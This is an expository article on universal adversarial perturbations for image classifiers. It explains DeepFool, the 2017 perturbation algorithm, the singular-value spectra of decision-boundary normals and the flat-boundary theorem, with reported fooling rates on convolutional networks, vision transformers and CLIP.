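# Singular values of decision-boundary normals and universal adversarial perturbations

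## Universal perturbations, decision boundaries and singular values

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. Researchers had known for some years that a barely visible change computed for one photograph could make a neural network mislabel that photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one pattern could do this for most photographs, without being recomputed for each new image.

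They also proposed a geometric reason. A classifier divides the space of images into regions, each with one label, and the surfaces between regions seem to face in related directions near many images. A perturbation that moves one image across a surface therefore has a good chance of doing the same to another. Singular values, which come from linear algebra, measure how closely those directions agree.

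### Images, classifiers and the decision boundary

A neural network receives a colour image as a list of numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is then a vector x in the d-dimensional space R^d, where d = 150,528 and each entry is between 0 and 255. Adding a perturbation v to an image means adding the two vectors entry by entry.

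Two norms measure the size of a perturbation. The l2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel value. For scale, ImageNet validation images have an average l2 norm of about 50,000 and an average l-infinity norm of about 250.

A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for every class k and returns the label with the highest score, written k̂(x). The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and on it the two highest scores tie. The minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest vector that takes x to this surface:

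r(x) = arg min ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

The length of r(x) is the distance from the image x to the boundary. Its direction, r(x)/‖r(x)‖, is the boundary normal, a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at the point nearest to x.

The right angle is easiest to explain with two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of f determines the label, and the boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0. Moving the image by r changes the score by w·r. Any part of r perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to w, which is perpendicular to the boundary. This perturbation is r(x) = −f(x)w/‖w‖². For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and r(x) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and moves the image to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

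If a ball centered at x grows until it first touches a curved boundary, the point of contact is x + r(x). If the boundary is smooth there, it must be tangent to the ball, since otherwise it would cut into the ball and some boundary point would lie closer to x. The vector r(x) is a radius of the ball, so it is perpendicular to the shared tangent plane and therefore to the boundary.

No formula gives r(x) exactly for a deep network. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates it by repeatedly treating the network as linear around the current point. For each other class k, the algorithm computes the gap between that class's score and the original class's score, along with the gradient of that gap. The size of the gap divided by the length of the gradient estimates the distance to the boundary with class k. The algorithm steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats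 from the new point until the label changes. The estimate of r(x) is the sum of the steps, multiplied by 1.02 so that the image lands clearly past the boundary.

DeepFool usually takes fewer than three rounds. On ImageNet, its average perturbation had 0.27% of the image's length for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that takes less computation, needed perturbations with 3.5% and 4.7% of the image's length. DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so a boundary normal computed this way is an estimate. The estimate is presumably better where the boundary is nearly flat between the image and the crossing point.

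### Universal perturbations and the 2017 algorithm

A universal perturbation is one fixed vector v that satisfies two conditions over the distribution μ of natural images:

1. ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ
2. P( k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The number ξ is the largest ℓp norm the perturbation may have. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, which in practice is the share of test images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. An image that moves from one wrong label to another therefore raises the fooling rate without changing the accuracy.

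Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 10 and, separately, an l2 budget of 2,000, both on the 0 to 255 scale. An l-infinity budget of 10 has since become common, and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses it throughout. At 224 by 224 pixels, a pattern that changes every value by exactly 10 has an l2 length of about 3,880, nearly twice the l2 budget. A pattern of length 2,000 has a root mean square change of about 5 per value, but it can concentrate the changes in a few places. Both patterns are small compared with an image of length 50,000, though a length of 2,000 is still roughly ten to twenty times that of the perturbation DeepFool finds for a single image.

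The algorithm for finding v appeared in a 2016 preprint and at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017. It works through a set of training images x₁, …, x_m and builds the perturbation up from individual pushes:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x_i and classify x_i + v. If the label already differs from the label of x_i, go on to the following image.
3. Otherwise run DeepFool from x_i + v to find the smallest extra push Δv_i that changes the label.
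4. Add the push to v.
5. If the new v exceeds the norm budget, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest vector inside the budget. For the l2 norm this shrinks v to length ξ, and for the l-infinity norm it clips every entry to the range from −ξ to ξ.
6. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on the training images. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

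Several passes are necessary because a push that moves a later image across the boundary, or the projection that follows, can bring an earlier image back. The procedure looks for a universal perturbation within the budget, not the smallest one. The result is also not unique. Five runs on GoogLeNet, each with the images in a different order, gave perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

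The algorithm is not guaranteed to succeed. If the pushes for different images had unrelated directions, each would do little to fool the network on other images, and the projection would gradually undo the effect of earlier pushes. But the algorithm reached high fooling rates on all six networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

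| Network | Fooling rate, l-infinity budget 10 | Fooling rate, l2 budget 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

A random vector of length 2,000 changed the label of only about 10% of images on CaffeNet, so size explains little of a universal perturbation's effect. Memorising the training images also explains little, because fooling rates on the validation set were at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the training images. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation images.

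The exact percentages deserve some caution, because a later test found lower ones. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the 2017 algorithm with the same l-infinity budget and number of training images. Its rates for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are about three points below the original ones, but it reports only 55.0% for GoogLeNet and 57.4% for ResNet-152, compared with the original 78.9% and 84.0%. Differences in the trained weights, image preparation or stopping rule could explain this. Newer methods reach higher rates on these old networks. The paper's own method reaches between 92.9% and 98.4% on five of them, and *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) reports between 81% and 96% without training images.

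### What singular values measure

Let n₁, …, n_n be the boundary normals at n images. The normal matrix N is the d × n matrix whose columns are these normals. The question is whether a few directions account for most of these vectors.

For any unit vector u, the dot product u·n_i is 1 if n_i points along u, 0 if the two are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The sum of the squared products over all images is large when many normals lie close to the line through u. The first left singular vector u₁ is the unit vector that maximizes this sum, and the first singular value σ₁ is the square root of the maximum. The second pair, u₂ and σ₂, comes from the same maximization over unit vectors perpendicular to u₁, and each later pair comes from unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The singular values in decreasing order form the spectrum of N.

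Every column of N has length 1, so the squared singular values always add up to n. This gives a convenient summary, the captured share:

s_k = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/n

The quantity s_k is the average squared length of the part of a normal that lies within the top k directions. If s_k is close to 1 for a k much smaller than n, the normals nearly lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The leading left singular vectors span the normal subspace, S_f.

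For example, if two unit vectors are at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, the best single direction is halfway between them. Each vector makes an angle of θ/2 with it, so their squared projections onto it sum to 2cos²(θ/2), or 1 + cos θ. The perpendicular direction in their plane gives 2sin²(θ/2), or 1 − cos θ. These sums are the two squared singular values. For parallel vectors they are 2 and 0, so one direction captures everything. For perpendicular vectors they are 1 and 1, so no direction in their plane is better than any other. At 60 degrees they are 1.5 and 0.5, so the halfway direction has a captured share of 75%.

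At 180 degrees the squared values are again 2 and 0, although the vectors now point in opposite directions, because singular values do not depend on the signs of the vectors. The sign does matter for a universal perturbation, because a step along v that takes one image towards the boundary may take another away from it. This motivates a weaker notion, the universal direction, which is a vector v such that, for most images, either adding v or subtracting it changes the label. Every universal perturbation is a universal direction, but a universal direction may need a different sign for different images. A fast-falling spectrum shows that the normals cluster around a few lines, but does not by itself show that one signed vector will work for most images.

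The two-vector case extends to n images. With a linear classifier for two classes, every normal is either w/‖w‖ or its negative, so N has one nonzero singular value, √n. If the n normals are mutually perpendicular, all n singular values equal 1 and s_k is k/n. Deep networks lie between these two cases. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the singular values for CaffeNet fall much faster than those for random unit vectors.

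### Universal perturbations on newer networks

Universal perturbations still work on most of the classifiers that researchers have tried in 2025 and 2026. A 2025 project at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested two algorithms on four ImageNet networks described in the project's summary as "relatively recent and compact". One was the 2017 algorithm, and the other was a 2018 algorithm by Khrulkov and Oseledets that builds perturbations from singular vectors of a network's layers. According to the summary, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, which the German computing centre HKHLR last updated in March 2026, the 2017 algorithm produced effective perturbations on all four networks when it had enough images. The 2018 algorithm did better with very small training sets, but its success depended heavily on the network. The summary doesn't name the networks or give their individual fooling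 rates, so the evidence it provides is limited.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention, are somewhat harder to fool than the older convolutional networks. With full access to the target network, *FG-UAP* (2022) reached fooling rates between 83.5% and 92.5% on three transformers, compared with 96.4% on the convolutional ResNet-50. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), Wang, Khosravy and colleagues computed a perturbation using only GoogLeNet. The same perturbation cut accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

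The broadest recent test concerns CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 CLIP image encoders to compute one perturbation with an l-infinity budget of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, then applied it to nine other encoders, seven of them transformers. On average, these nine lost 63.4% of their original ImageNet accuracy. The perturbation also degraded larger models that caption images or answer questions about them, with losses from 4% to 67% depending on the model and the task.

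Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* that a fixed universal perturbation has little effect on VGGT, a transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from several photographs. They attribute this to the variety of scene geometry, which a single pattern cannot adapt to, and propose a network that generates a new perturbation for each scene. VGGT outputs depths, camera positions and point clouds, so it has no class labels to change and no decision boundary in the sense used here.

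## How quickly the singular values of boundary normals fall

A universal perturbation with an l2 norm of 2,000 fools CaffeNet on about 85% of images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried other vectors of comparable length: a perturbation computed for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the single-image perturbations over the whole training sample, and the average ImageNet image. All of these fooled the network far less often than the universal perturbation. This gap led them to measure how the boundary normals at different images are related.

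### Why random noise needs to be so large

A random vector must be long to reach a decision boundary because very little of it points along the boundary's normal. In d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed unit normal is typically about 1/√d in size, so a random vector needs a length of about √d‖r‖ to reach a flat boundary at distance ‖r‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the length of their universal perturbation.

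With d = 150,528, √d is about 388, so the estimate of 20,000 for a random perturbation corresponds to a boundary distance of about 52. DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet, at 0.27% of the image's length, suggests a distance closer to 135 and a random perturbation of about 52,000, so 20,000 is probably best read as an order of magnitude. A random vector of length 2,000 typically moves an image about 5 units towards or away from its nearest boundary, much less than either distance. The 10% of images whose labels it changes presumably lie unusually close to a boundary.

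Even a carefully chosen vector of length 2,000 would cross few of the boundaries if the normals at different images were unrelated. Suppose the normals were mutually perpendicular and every boundary was flat and 52 units away. To cross the boundary near a given image, v would need a component of at least 52 along that image's normal. The squared components of v along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than ‖v‖², so a vector of length 2,000 could cross at most 2,000²/52², or about 1,500, of these boundaries. The image space can hold 150,528 perpendicular normals, so this is about 1% of the boundaries. To cross them all, v would need a length of √d × 52, the same as for random noise.

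The universal perturbation fools 85% of images, so the normals at different images must be related, the boundaries must be far from flat, or both. The singular values of the normal matrix test whether the normals are related.

### Building the normal matrix

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the matrix N from images in the validation set. Each column is a minimal perturbation r(x_i) divided by its length, so every image has the same weight. Without this division, images far from the boundary would have the longest columns and the most influence on the singular values.

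The singular values of N can be calculated from the n × n matrix NᵀN, whose eigenvalues are their squares. Its entries are the dot products n_i·n_j, which are the cosines of the angles between pairs of normals. For 1,000 ImageNet images, NᵀN has one million entries. The d × d matrix NNᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues but about 22.7 billion entries.

The squared singular values of N always add up to n, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of NᵀN, and each of those n entries is 1. The spectrum shows only how this total is divided among the directions, and the captured share s_k is the fraction that belongs to the top k.

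Suppose that each of 1,000 normals is 0.6 times a shared unit vector e plus 0.8 times a unit vector of its own, and that these individual vectors are perpendicular to e and to one another. Any two normals then have a dot product of 0.36. The largest singular value is about 19.0 and the other 999 are 0.8. The largest accounts for about 36% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the remaining 64% is spread evenly over the others.

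### The baseline of unrelated normals

A falling spectrum is informative only when compared with the spectrum of unrelated vectors. The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.0026 for ImageNet images, so most pairs are within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular. For random vectors with n much smaller than d, NᵀN is therefore close to the identity matrix, all the singular values are close to 1, and s_k is close to k/n.

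The small dot products add up as n grows. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result in random-matrix theory, the singular values of n random unit vectors lie between about 1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d) when n is below d. When n is above d, only d singular values are nonzero, and they lie between about √(n/d) − 1 and √(n/d) + 1. The law gives the following ranges for three common image collections, including CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

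| Images | d | n | Nonzero singular values of random unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10,000 | 0.74 to 1.26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 50,000 | 0.42 to 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 500 | 0.60 to 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10,000 | 0.80 to 2.80 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1,000 | 0.13 to 2.13 |

The singular values therefore fall even for unrelated vectors when n is not small compared with d. This matters most for small images, where a few thousand normals are enough to span the space.

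The captured share can also exaggerate how much structure the normals have in common, because the singular vectors are fitted to those same normals. With 1,000 random unit vectors in the ImageNet space, the top 100 directions capture a little over 10% of the total. For a new random vector, the same directions capture only 100/d on average, or 0.07%. A convincing test of shared structure therefore needs images that did not contribute to N.

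### The CaffeNet spectrum

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the singular values of N for CaffeNet beside those of a matrix whose columns were random unit vectors. The singular values of N decayed quickly, while those of the random matrix decayed slowly, as the baseline predicts. They concluded that a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions contains most of the normals near natural images.

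They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not been used to compute N. The vector fooled the network on nearly 38% of these images.

| Perturbation of l2 norm 2,000 on CaffeNet | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random vector in the whole image space | 10% |
| Random vector in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
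| Universal perturbation from the 2017 algorithm | about 85% |

The fooling test is stronger evidence than the plot. If the leading singular vectors had merely fitted the sample, a random combination of them should have fooled the classifier on new images no more often than ordinary noise. The size of the improvement is also plausible. A random vector of length 2,000 from the 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of size 200 along a unit normal in that subspace, compared with about 5 for a random vector from the whole space. The larger component is enough to reach most boundaries, but its sign is random. If each image had only one flat boundary nearby, a random vector would point away from it about half the time, and the fooling rate could not go much above 50%.

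The shared subspace also helps explain why the 2017 algorithm can learn from so few images. A sample of 500 images is very small compared with 150,528 dimensions, but it may be enough to find the leading directions if there are only a few. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also make this argument.

They attribute the remaining gap, from 38% to 85%, to their algorithm searching for an especially effective direction instead of taking one at random. That is probably part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the universal perturbation lies in the 100-dimensional subspace, so the algorithm may also use directions outside it.

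It is also unclear how small the subspace is. In a linear classifier with L classes, each normal is parallel to a difference w_i − w_j between two classes' weight vectors, and these differences span at most L − 1 dimensions. For a linear ImageNet classifier, N would therefore have at most 999 nonzero singular values, however many images went into it. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), states that for deep networks the dimension of the normals' subspace is typically larger than the number of classes. This is compatible with the success of the first 100 directions if the singular values fall quickly at first and then slowly.

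### Other networks and other attack directions

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, repeated the measurement with three kinds of direction. They used a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10 and computed, for each test image:

- the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest
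- the fast gradient sign direction, which keeps only the sign of each entry of that gradient
- the DeepFool direction

Only the DeepFool direction estimates the boundary normal. The loss gradient is parallel to the normal for a linear classifier with two classes, but with more classes it mixes the directions towards several boundaries. The sign step then changes the direction further, because it changes every pixel value by the same magnitude.

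The singular values dropped for all three kinds of direction, which suggests that the result does not depend on some peculiarity of DeepFool. The similar trend with 500 and 10,000 images suggests that a few hundred are enough to reveal the leading directions. The random baseline differs between the two sample sizes, though. With 500 images, random vectors would have singular values of at most about 1.4. With 10,000, the values would reach about 2.8 and be exactly zero after the 3,072nd, because the images have only 3,072 dimensions.

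In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) studied two-class classifiers and used the captured share in theorems that give lower bounds on fooling rates. For each of three networks, they computed 1,000 gradient directions, each the gradient of the network's score at an image, scaled to unit length. Two of the networks were small, with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units, and used simulated data. One had random weights throughout, and the other had random hidden weights and a trained output layer. The third was LeNet, an early convolutional network, fully trained to tell the digit 0 from the digit 8.

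In all three cases, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others. For comparison, 1,000 random directions in 784 dimensions would give a largest eigenvalue of about 0.0045, only three or four times the average. Dohmatob and colleagues also used the leading eigenvector as a perturbation on separate test data, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with the perturbation's length. The network with random weights showed the same pattern, so a dominant direction does not require training, at least in such a small network.

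The gradient at an image is parallel to the normal at the nearest boundary point if the score is linear between the two points. If the gradient changes direction between them, the two vectors may not be parallel.

### Subtracting the mean direction

Dohmatob and colleagues subtracted the average direction before computing their eigenvalues, whereas the columns of N keep it. This changes what the spectrum measures. Let m be the average of the n normals, and let C be their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary around m. With a divisor of n,

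NNᵀ/n = C + mmᵀ

The eigenvalues on the left sum to 1, and those of C sum to 1 − ‖m‖². Subtracting the mean therefore removes any component that the normals share with the same sign.

Subtracting m can change the spectrum drastically. For a linear classifier and images from only one of its two classes, every normal is the same vector. N then has a single nonzero singular value, so s₁ = 1, but C is zero and has no nonzero eigenvalues. In the example with 0.6 of a shared vector and 0.8 of private ones, N has one singular value of 19.0 and 999 of 0.8. Subtraction removes the shared vector and leaves eigenvalues that are all equal. The plot would show no special direction, although e has a dot product of 0.6 with every normal. If the normals instead point both ways along a line equally often, m is zero and the subtraction changes nothing.

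The mean matters particularly for universal perturbations, because a vector that is added with the same sign to every image works better when the normals agree in sign. Dohmatob and colleagues define their covariance matrix over images that the classifier assigns to the same class, whose normals are likely to agree in sign.

Subtracting the mean makes the result conservative in one respect. Adding mmᵀ back never lowers an eigenvalue, so the top k directions of the uncentred matrix capture at least as much as the eigenvalues of C indicate. But adding it back can change the shape of the spectrum, since the mean may add a second large eigenvalue. An appendix to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* defines the matrix without the subtraction, so plots that use different versions may not be directly comparable.

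### A counterexample from speech

A measurement on audio shows that a steep spectrum is not enough on its own. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) trained a convolutional network to recognise short spoken commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop", each recorded as 16,000 values. They ran DeepFool on the raw waveforms, scaled the perturbations to length 1 and compared their singular values with those of random vectors.

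The two spectra fell at nearly the same slow rate. In this form, the perturbations showed no significant correlation, even though universal perturbations fooled the network on up to 46% of test recordings.

Before the waveform reaches the network, a fixed calculation converts it into 99 × 40 numbers that summarise the frequencies in successive short frames. When Vadillo and colleagues measured the changes that the DeepFool perturbations caused in these numbers, the singular values fell roughly exponentially, and fewer than about 150 directions held most of the information. But the singular values also fell quickly for random noise added to the waveform, so much of the fall evidently came from the conversion rather than from the decision boundary.

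The fooling rates did differ between the DeepFool and noise subspaces. Vadillo and colleagues drew random vectors from the span of up to 100 leading singular vectors and scaled them to a length of 100, about the size of the change a universal perturbation causes in the frequency numbers. Vectors from the DeepFool subspace fooled the network on about 48% of recordings, compared with 17% for vectors from the noise subspace. With 500 singular vectors, the rate for the DeepFool subspace dropped to about 18%, so the directions that fooled the network were among the leading singular vectors.

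A stricter control for images would use random vectors with the same spatial frequencies as the real normals. Gradients of a convolutional network have spatial patterns that random unit vectors lack, and smooth or repetitive patterns resemble one another more than independent pixel noise does. Some of the difference between the two CaffeNet curves could come from such patterns. The held-out fooling test partly addresses this concern, but its 10% comparison figure also comes from noise without spatial patterns.

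### What the spectra leave unsettled

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a number of dimensions from a spectrum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 singular vectors for their test without deriving that number from the spectrum. They published the spectrum as a curve, and their text gives neither the number of images in N nor any individual singular value, so the share of the spectrum that those 100 directions capture is unknown.

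Kamath and colleagues define an intrinsic dimension, equal to n/σ₁² in terms of N, but don't report its value. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead counts the directions needed to reach 95% of the total. The counts were 105, 84, 54 and 36 for gradients at four hidden layers of VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer had between 8,192 and 16,384 values. These counts don't apply to N, because they describe hidden layers instead of pixels and give more weight to images with larger gradients.

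The choice of rule can make a large difference. In the example with one singular value of 19.0 and 999 of 0.8, the intrinsic dimension is only 2.8 because the leading direction is so strong, but it takes 922 directions to reach 95% because the tail is so long. The leading directions are probably more important for universal perturbations, but a claim that the normals "lie in" a small subspace depends on the tail.

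Errors in DeepFool's estimates of the normals are another source of uncertainty. Errors in unrelated random directions would make the spectrum look flatter than it is. For example, an error of 30 degrees at every image would multiply the share captured by a small subspace by about cos²30°, or 0.75. Errors in the same direction at many images would instead look like shared geometry. Plain gradients give similar results, which makes shared error less likely to be the whole explanation, but this comparison does not measure the error.

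Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published fooling rates for six ImageNet networks but a spectrum for only one, so their results cannot show whether a steeper spectrum goes with a higher fooling rate. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) offers a hint from MNIST, where the singular values fall quickly for an ordinary network and more slowly after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist perturbed inputs.

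### Newer models and other meanings of "low rank"

A literature search found no spectrum of boundary normals for vision transformers, CLIP or other recent models, although the search for CLIP was less complete. Universal perturbations work on many of these models, but saying that the models' normals are as concentrated as CaffeNet's would be a guess.

Some recent papers use similar terms for different measurements. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the singular vectors of linear transformations inside transformers that combine images and text, and identifies the directions with the smallest singular values as a weak point. Those singular values measure how strongly a layer amplifies a signal, not whether the boundary normals at different images agree.

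*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (2024) and *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) both find that adversarial perturbations are approximately low-rank, but they treat each colour channel of a single image as a matrix of pixels. A perturbation can have low rank in this sense without resembling the perturbation for any other image. If the perturbations for 224 images were each confined to a different row of pixels, every perturbation would have rank one within each channel, but the 224 normals would be mutually perpendicular and the singular values of N would all be equal.

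*Subspace Defense* (2024) comes closer because it stacks perturbations from many inputs in one matrix, but the inputs are sentences, and the matrix's columns correspond to features that a text classifier has learned. The singular values of the perturbations fell faster than those of the perturbed sentences' features, which suggests that shared directions also occur outside images. Some of that concentration could come from how the model represents its inputs, as with the frequency numbers in the speech experiment.

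## Why one perturbation can cross many flat boundaries

A random vector from a small subspace that contains the boundary normals has a much larger component along each normal than a random vector from the whole image space. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) makes this precise by proving that if the boundary near each image is roughly flat and the normals lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, there is a universal perturbation whose length is of order √m times the distance to the boundary. The work later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018).

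### The flat-boundary theorem

The theorem concerns universal directions, so an image counts as fooled if either x + v or x − v has a new label. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Every image is at the same distance from the boundary, which serves as the unit of length, so ‖r(x)‖ = 1.
2. There is an m-dimensional subspace S that contains most of every normal. If P_S r(x) is the part of r(x) inside S, then ‖P_S r(x)‖ ≥ 1 − ξ for almost all images.
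3. The boundary does not bend away from the image. For any v of length at most ρ, if |r(x)·v| ≥ ‖r(x)‖², then the label changes at x + v or at x − v.

The symbol ξ stands here for the defect, the most that any normal's length can shrink when projected onto S. It is not the norm budget of the 2017 algorithm. The conclusion is that for

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

some vector v of length at most ρ changes the label, with one sign or the other, for at least a share 1 − δ of images. The number e is 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. If the images are at distance ‖r‖ from the boundary instead of 1, the bound is ρ‖r‖.

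The third assumption allows the boundary to bend towards the image, which only makes it easier to cross. The second assumption applies to almost every image, which makes it stricter than a condition on the average. It also uses lengths, while the captured share uses squared lengths. If every normal has a part of length 0.9 inside S, the defect is 0.1 but the captured share is 81%.

### The proof

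The proof chooses v at random and shows that it works on average.

1. Draw v uniformly from the vectors of length ρ in S.
2. Take one image x. Since v lies in S, the part of r(x) outside S is perpendicular to v and contributes nothing to r(x)·v. The product is therefore ρ‖P_S r(x)‖t, where t is the dot product of a fixed unit vector in S and a random one.
3. By the third assumption, the label changes for one of the two signs whenever |r(x)·v| ≥ 1. The length ρ‖P_S r(x)‖ is at least √(em)/δ, so it is enough that |t| ≥ δ/√(em).
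4. In m dimensions, t is typically about 1/√m in size. A standard bound for random unit vectors shows that |t| falls below δ/√(em) with probability at most δ. The random v therefore works for this image with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. The same holds for almost every image. Averaged over all choices of v, the share of fooled images is then at least 1 − δ, and at least one v must do as well as the average.

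The fifth step swaps the order of two averages to get from the chance that a random v fools a fixed image to the share of images that a fixed v fools. No step requires searching for a good v, so a random vector from S should already do well if the assumptions hold.

### Comparing √m with √d

The typical size of t explains why the dimension of the subspace matters so much. A random vector in S needs a length of about √m‖r‖ to reach the boundary, while a random vector in the whole space needs about √d‖r‖. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved the √d rule for linear classifiers and for classifiers whose boundaries have little curvature. They also considered the shortest vector in a random m-dimensional subspace that fools the classifier on a given image. Its length is about √(d/m)‖r‖.

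For ImageNet images at the estimated boundary distance of 52, with m = 100, the lengths are as follows.

| Vector | Typical length needed | Length if ‖r‖ = 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation for the image | ‖r‖ | 52 |
| Random vector in a subspace that contains the normal | √m‖r‖ | 520 |
| Best vector for the image in a random subspace | √(d/m)‖r‖ | about 2,000 |
| Random vector in the whole space | √d‖r‖ | about 20,000 |

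A random vector from the right subspace is thus shorter than the best vector from a random subspace, even though the attacker can fit the second vector to the image.

The theorem applies directly to linear classifiers with m = L − 1 and ξ = 0, because the normals for L classes span at most L − 1 dimensions. For ten classes and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 25 times the distance to the boundary. For 1,000 classes, it is about 260 times that distance, or 13,500 when the distance is 52. With m = d, the bound at the same distance would be about 166,000, so the small number of classes reduces it by a factor of 12.

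Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that this does not fully explain deep networks, whose normals typically need more dimensions than there are classes. For CaffeNet, which has 1,000 classes, the bound would then exceed 13,500, while the actual universal perturbation has a length of 2,000. This gap led them to study the curvature of the boundary.

The bound is also loose when its assumptions hold exactly. For a linear classifier with two classes, m is 1 and a vector of length ‖r‖ along the normal reaches every boundary, but the theorem gives 8.2‖r‖ for δ = 0.2. For m = 100 and a distance of 52, the theorem gives about 4,300, but a length of about 2,050 is enough. This is because the component of a random v along a normal in S is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation ‖v‖/√m, and such a variable exceeds 0.253 standard deviations in size 80% of the time. The theorem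 is therefore better evidence for the √m rule than for any particular length.

One perturbation can cross all the flat boundaries even if their normals do not lie near a small subspace, provided that the normals share a component. In the earlier example, 1,000 normals each contain 0.6 of a shared unit vector e, and it takes 922 directions to reach 95% of the total. A vector along e with length ‖r‖/0.6 still crosses every boundary. If ‖r‖ is 52, this length is only about 87. The theorem covers this case with m = 1 and ξ = 0.4, and its bound for δ = 0.2 is about 710. The long tail of a spectrum may therefore matter little for universal perturbations if the first few directions contain a substantial part of every normal.

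### An estimate for CaffeNet

These formulas allow a rough check of the CaffeNet experiment, in which random vectors of length 2,000 from the span of 100 singular vectors fooled the network on nearly 38% of images. The calculation below is not in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' papers.

Suppose that every normal lies entirely in the 100-dimensional subspace and that each image has one flat boundary at a distance of 52. The random vector's component along a normal has a standard deviation of 2,000/√100, or 200. The boundary is therefore 0.26 standard deviations away, and a normally distributed component crosses it about 40% of the time, which is close to the measured 38%.

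Some of this agreement must be luck, because the estimated fooling rate depends on the assumed distance and on the assumption that the subspace contains the normals. DeepFool's average perturbation suggests a distance of about 135 instead of 52, and the subspace surely misses part of the normals.

| Share of each normal's squared length inside the subspace | Boundary distance 52 | Boundary distance 135 |
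|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 36% | 17% |
| 25% | 30% | 9% |

At a distance of 52, halving the captured share lowers the estimate by only four percentage points, so the measured 38% is weak evidence about how much of the normals the 100 directions capture. Additional boundaries would raise the estimate. If an image had two boundaries at a distance of 52, with normals inside the subspace and perpendicular to each other, the chance of crossing at least one would be about 64%.

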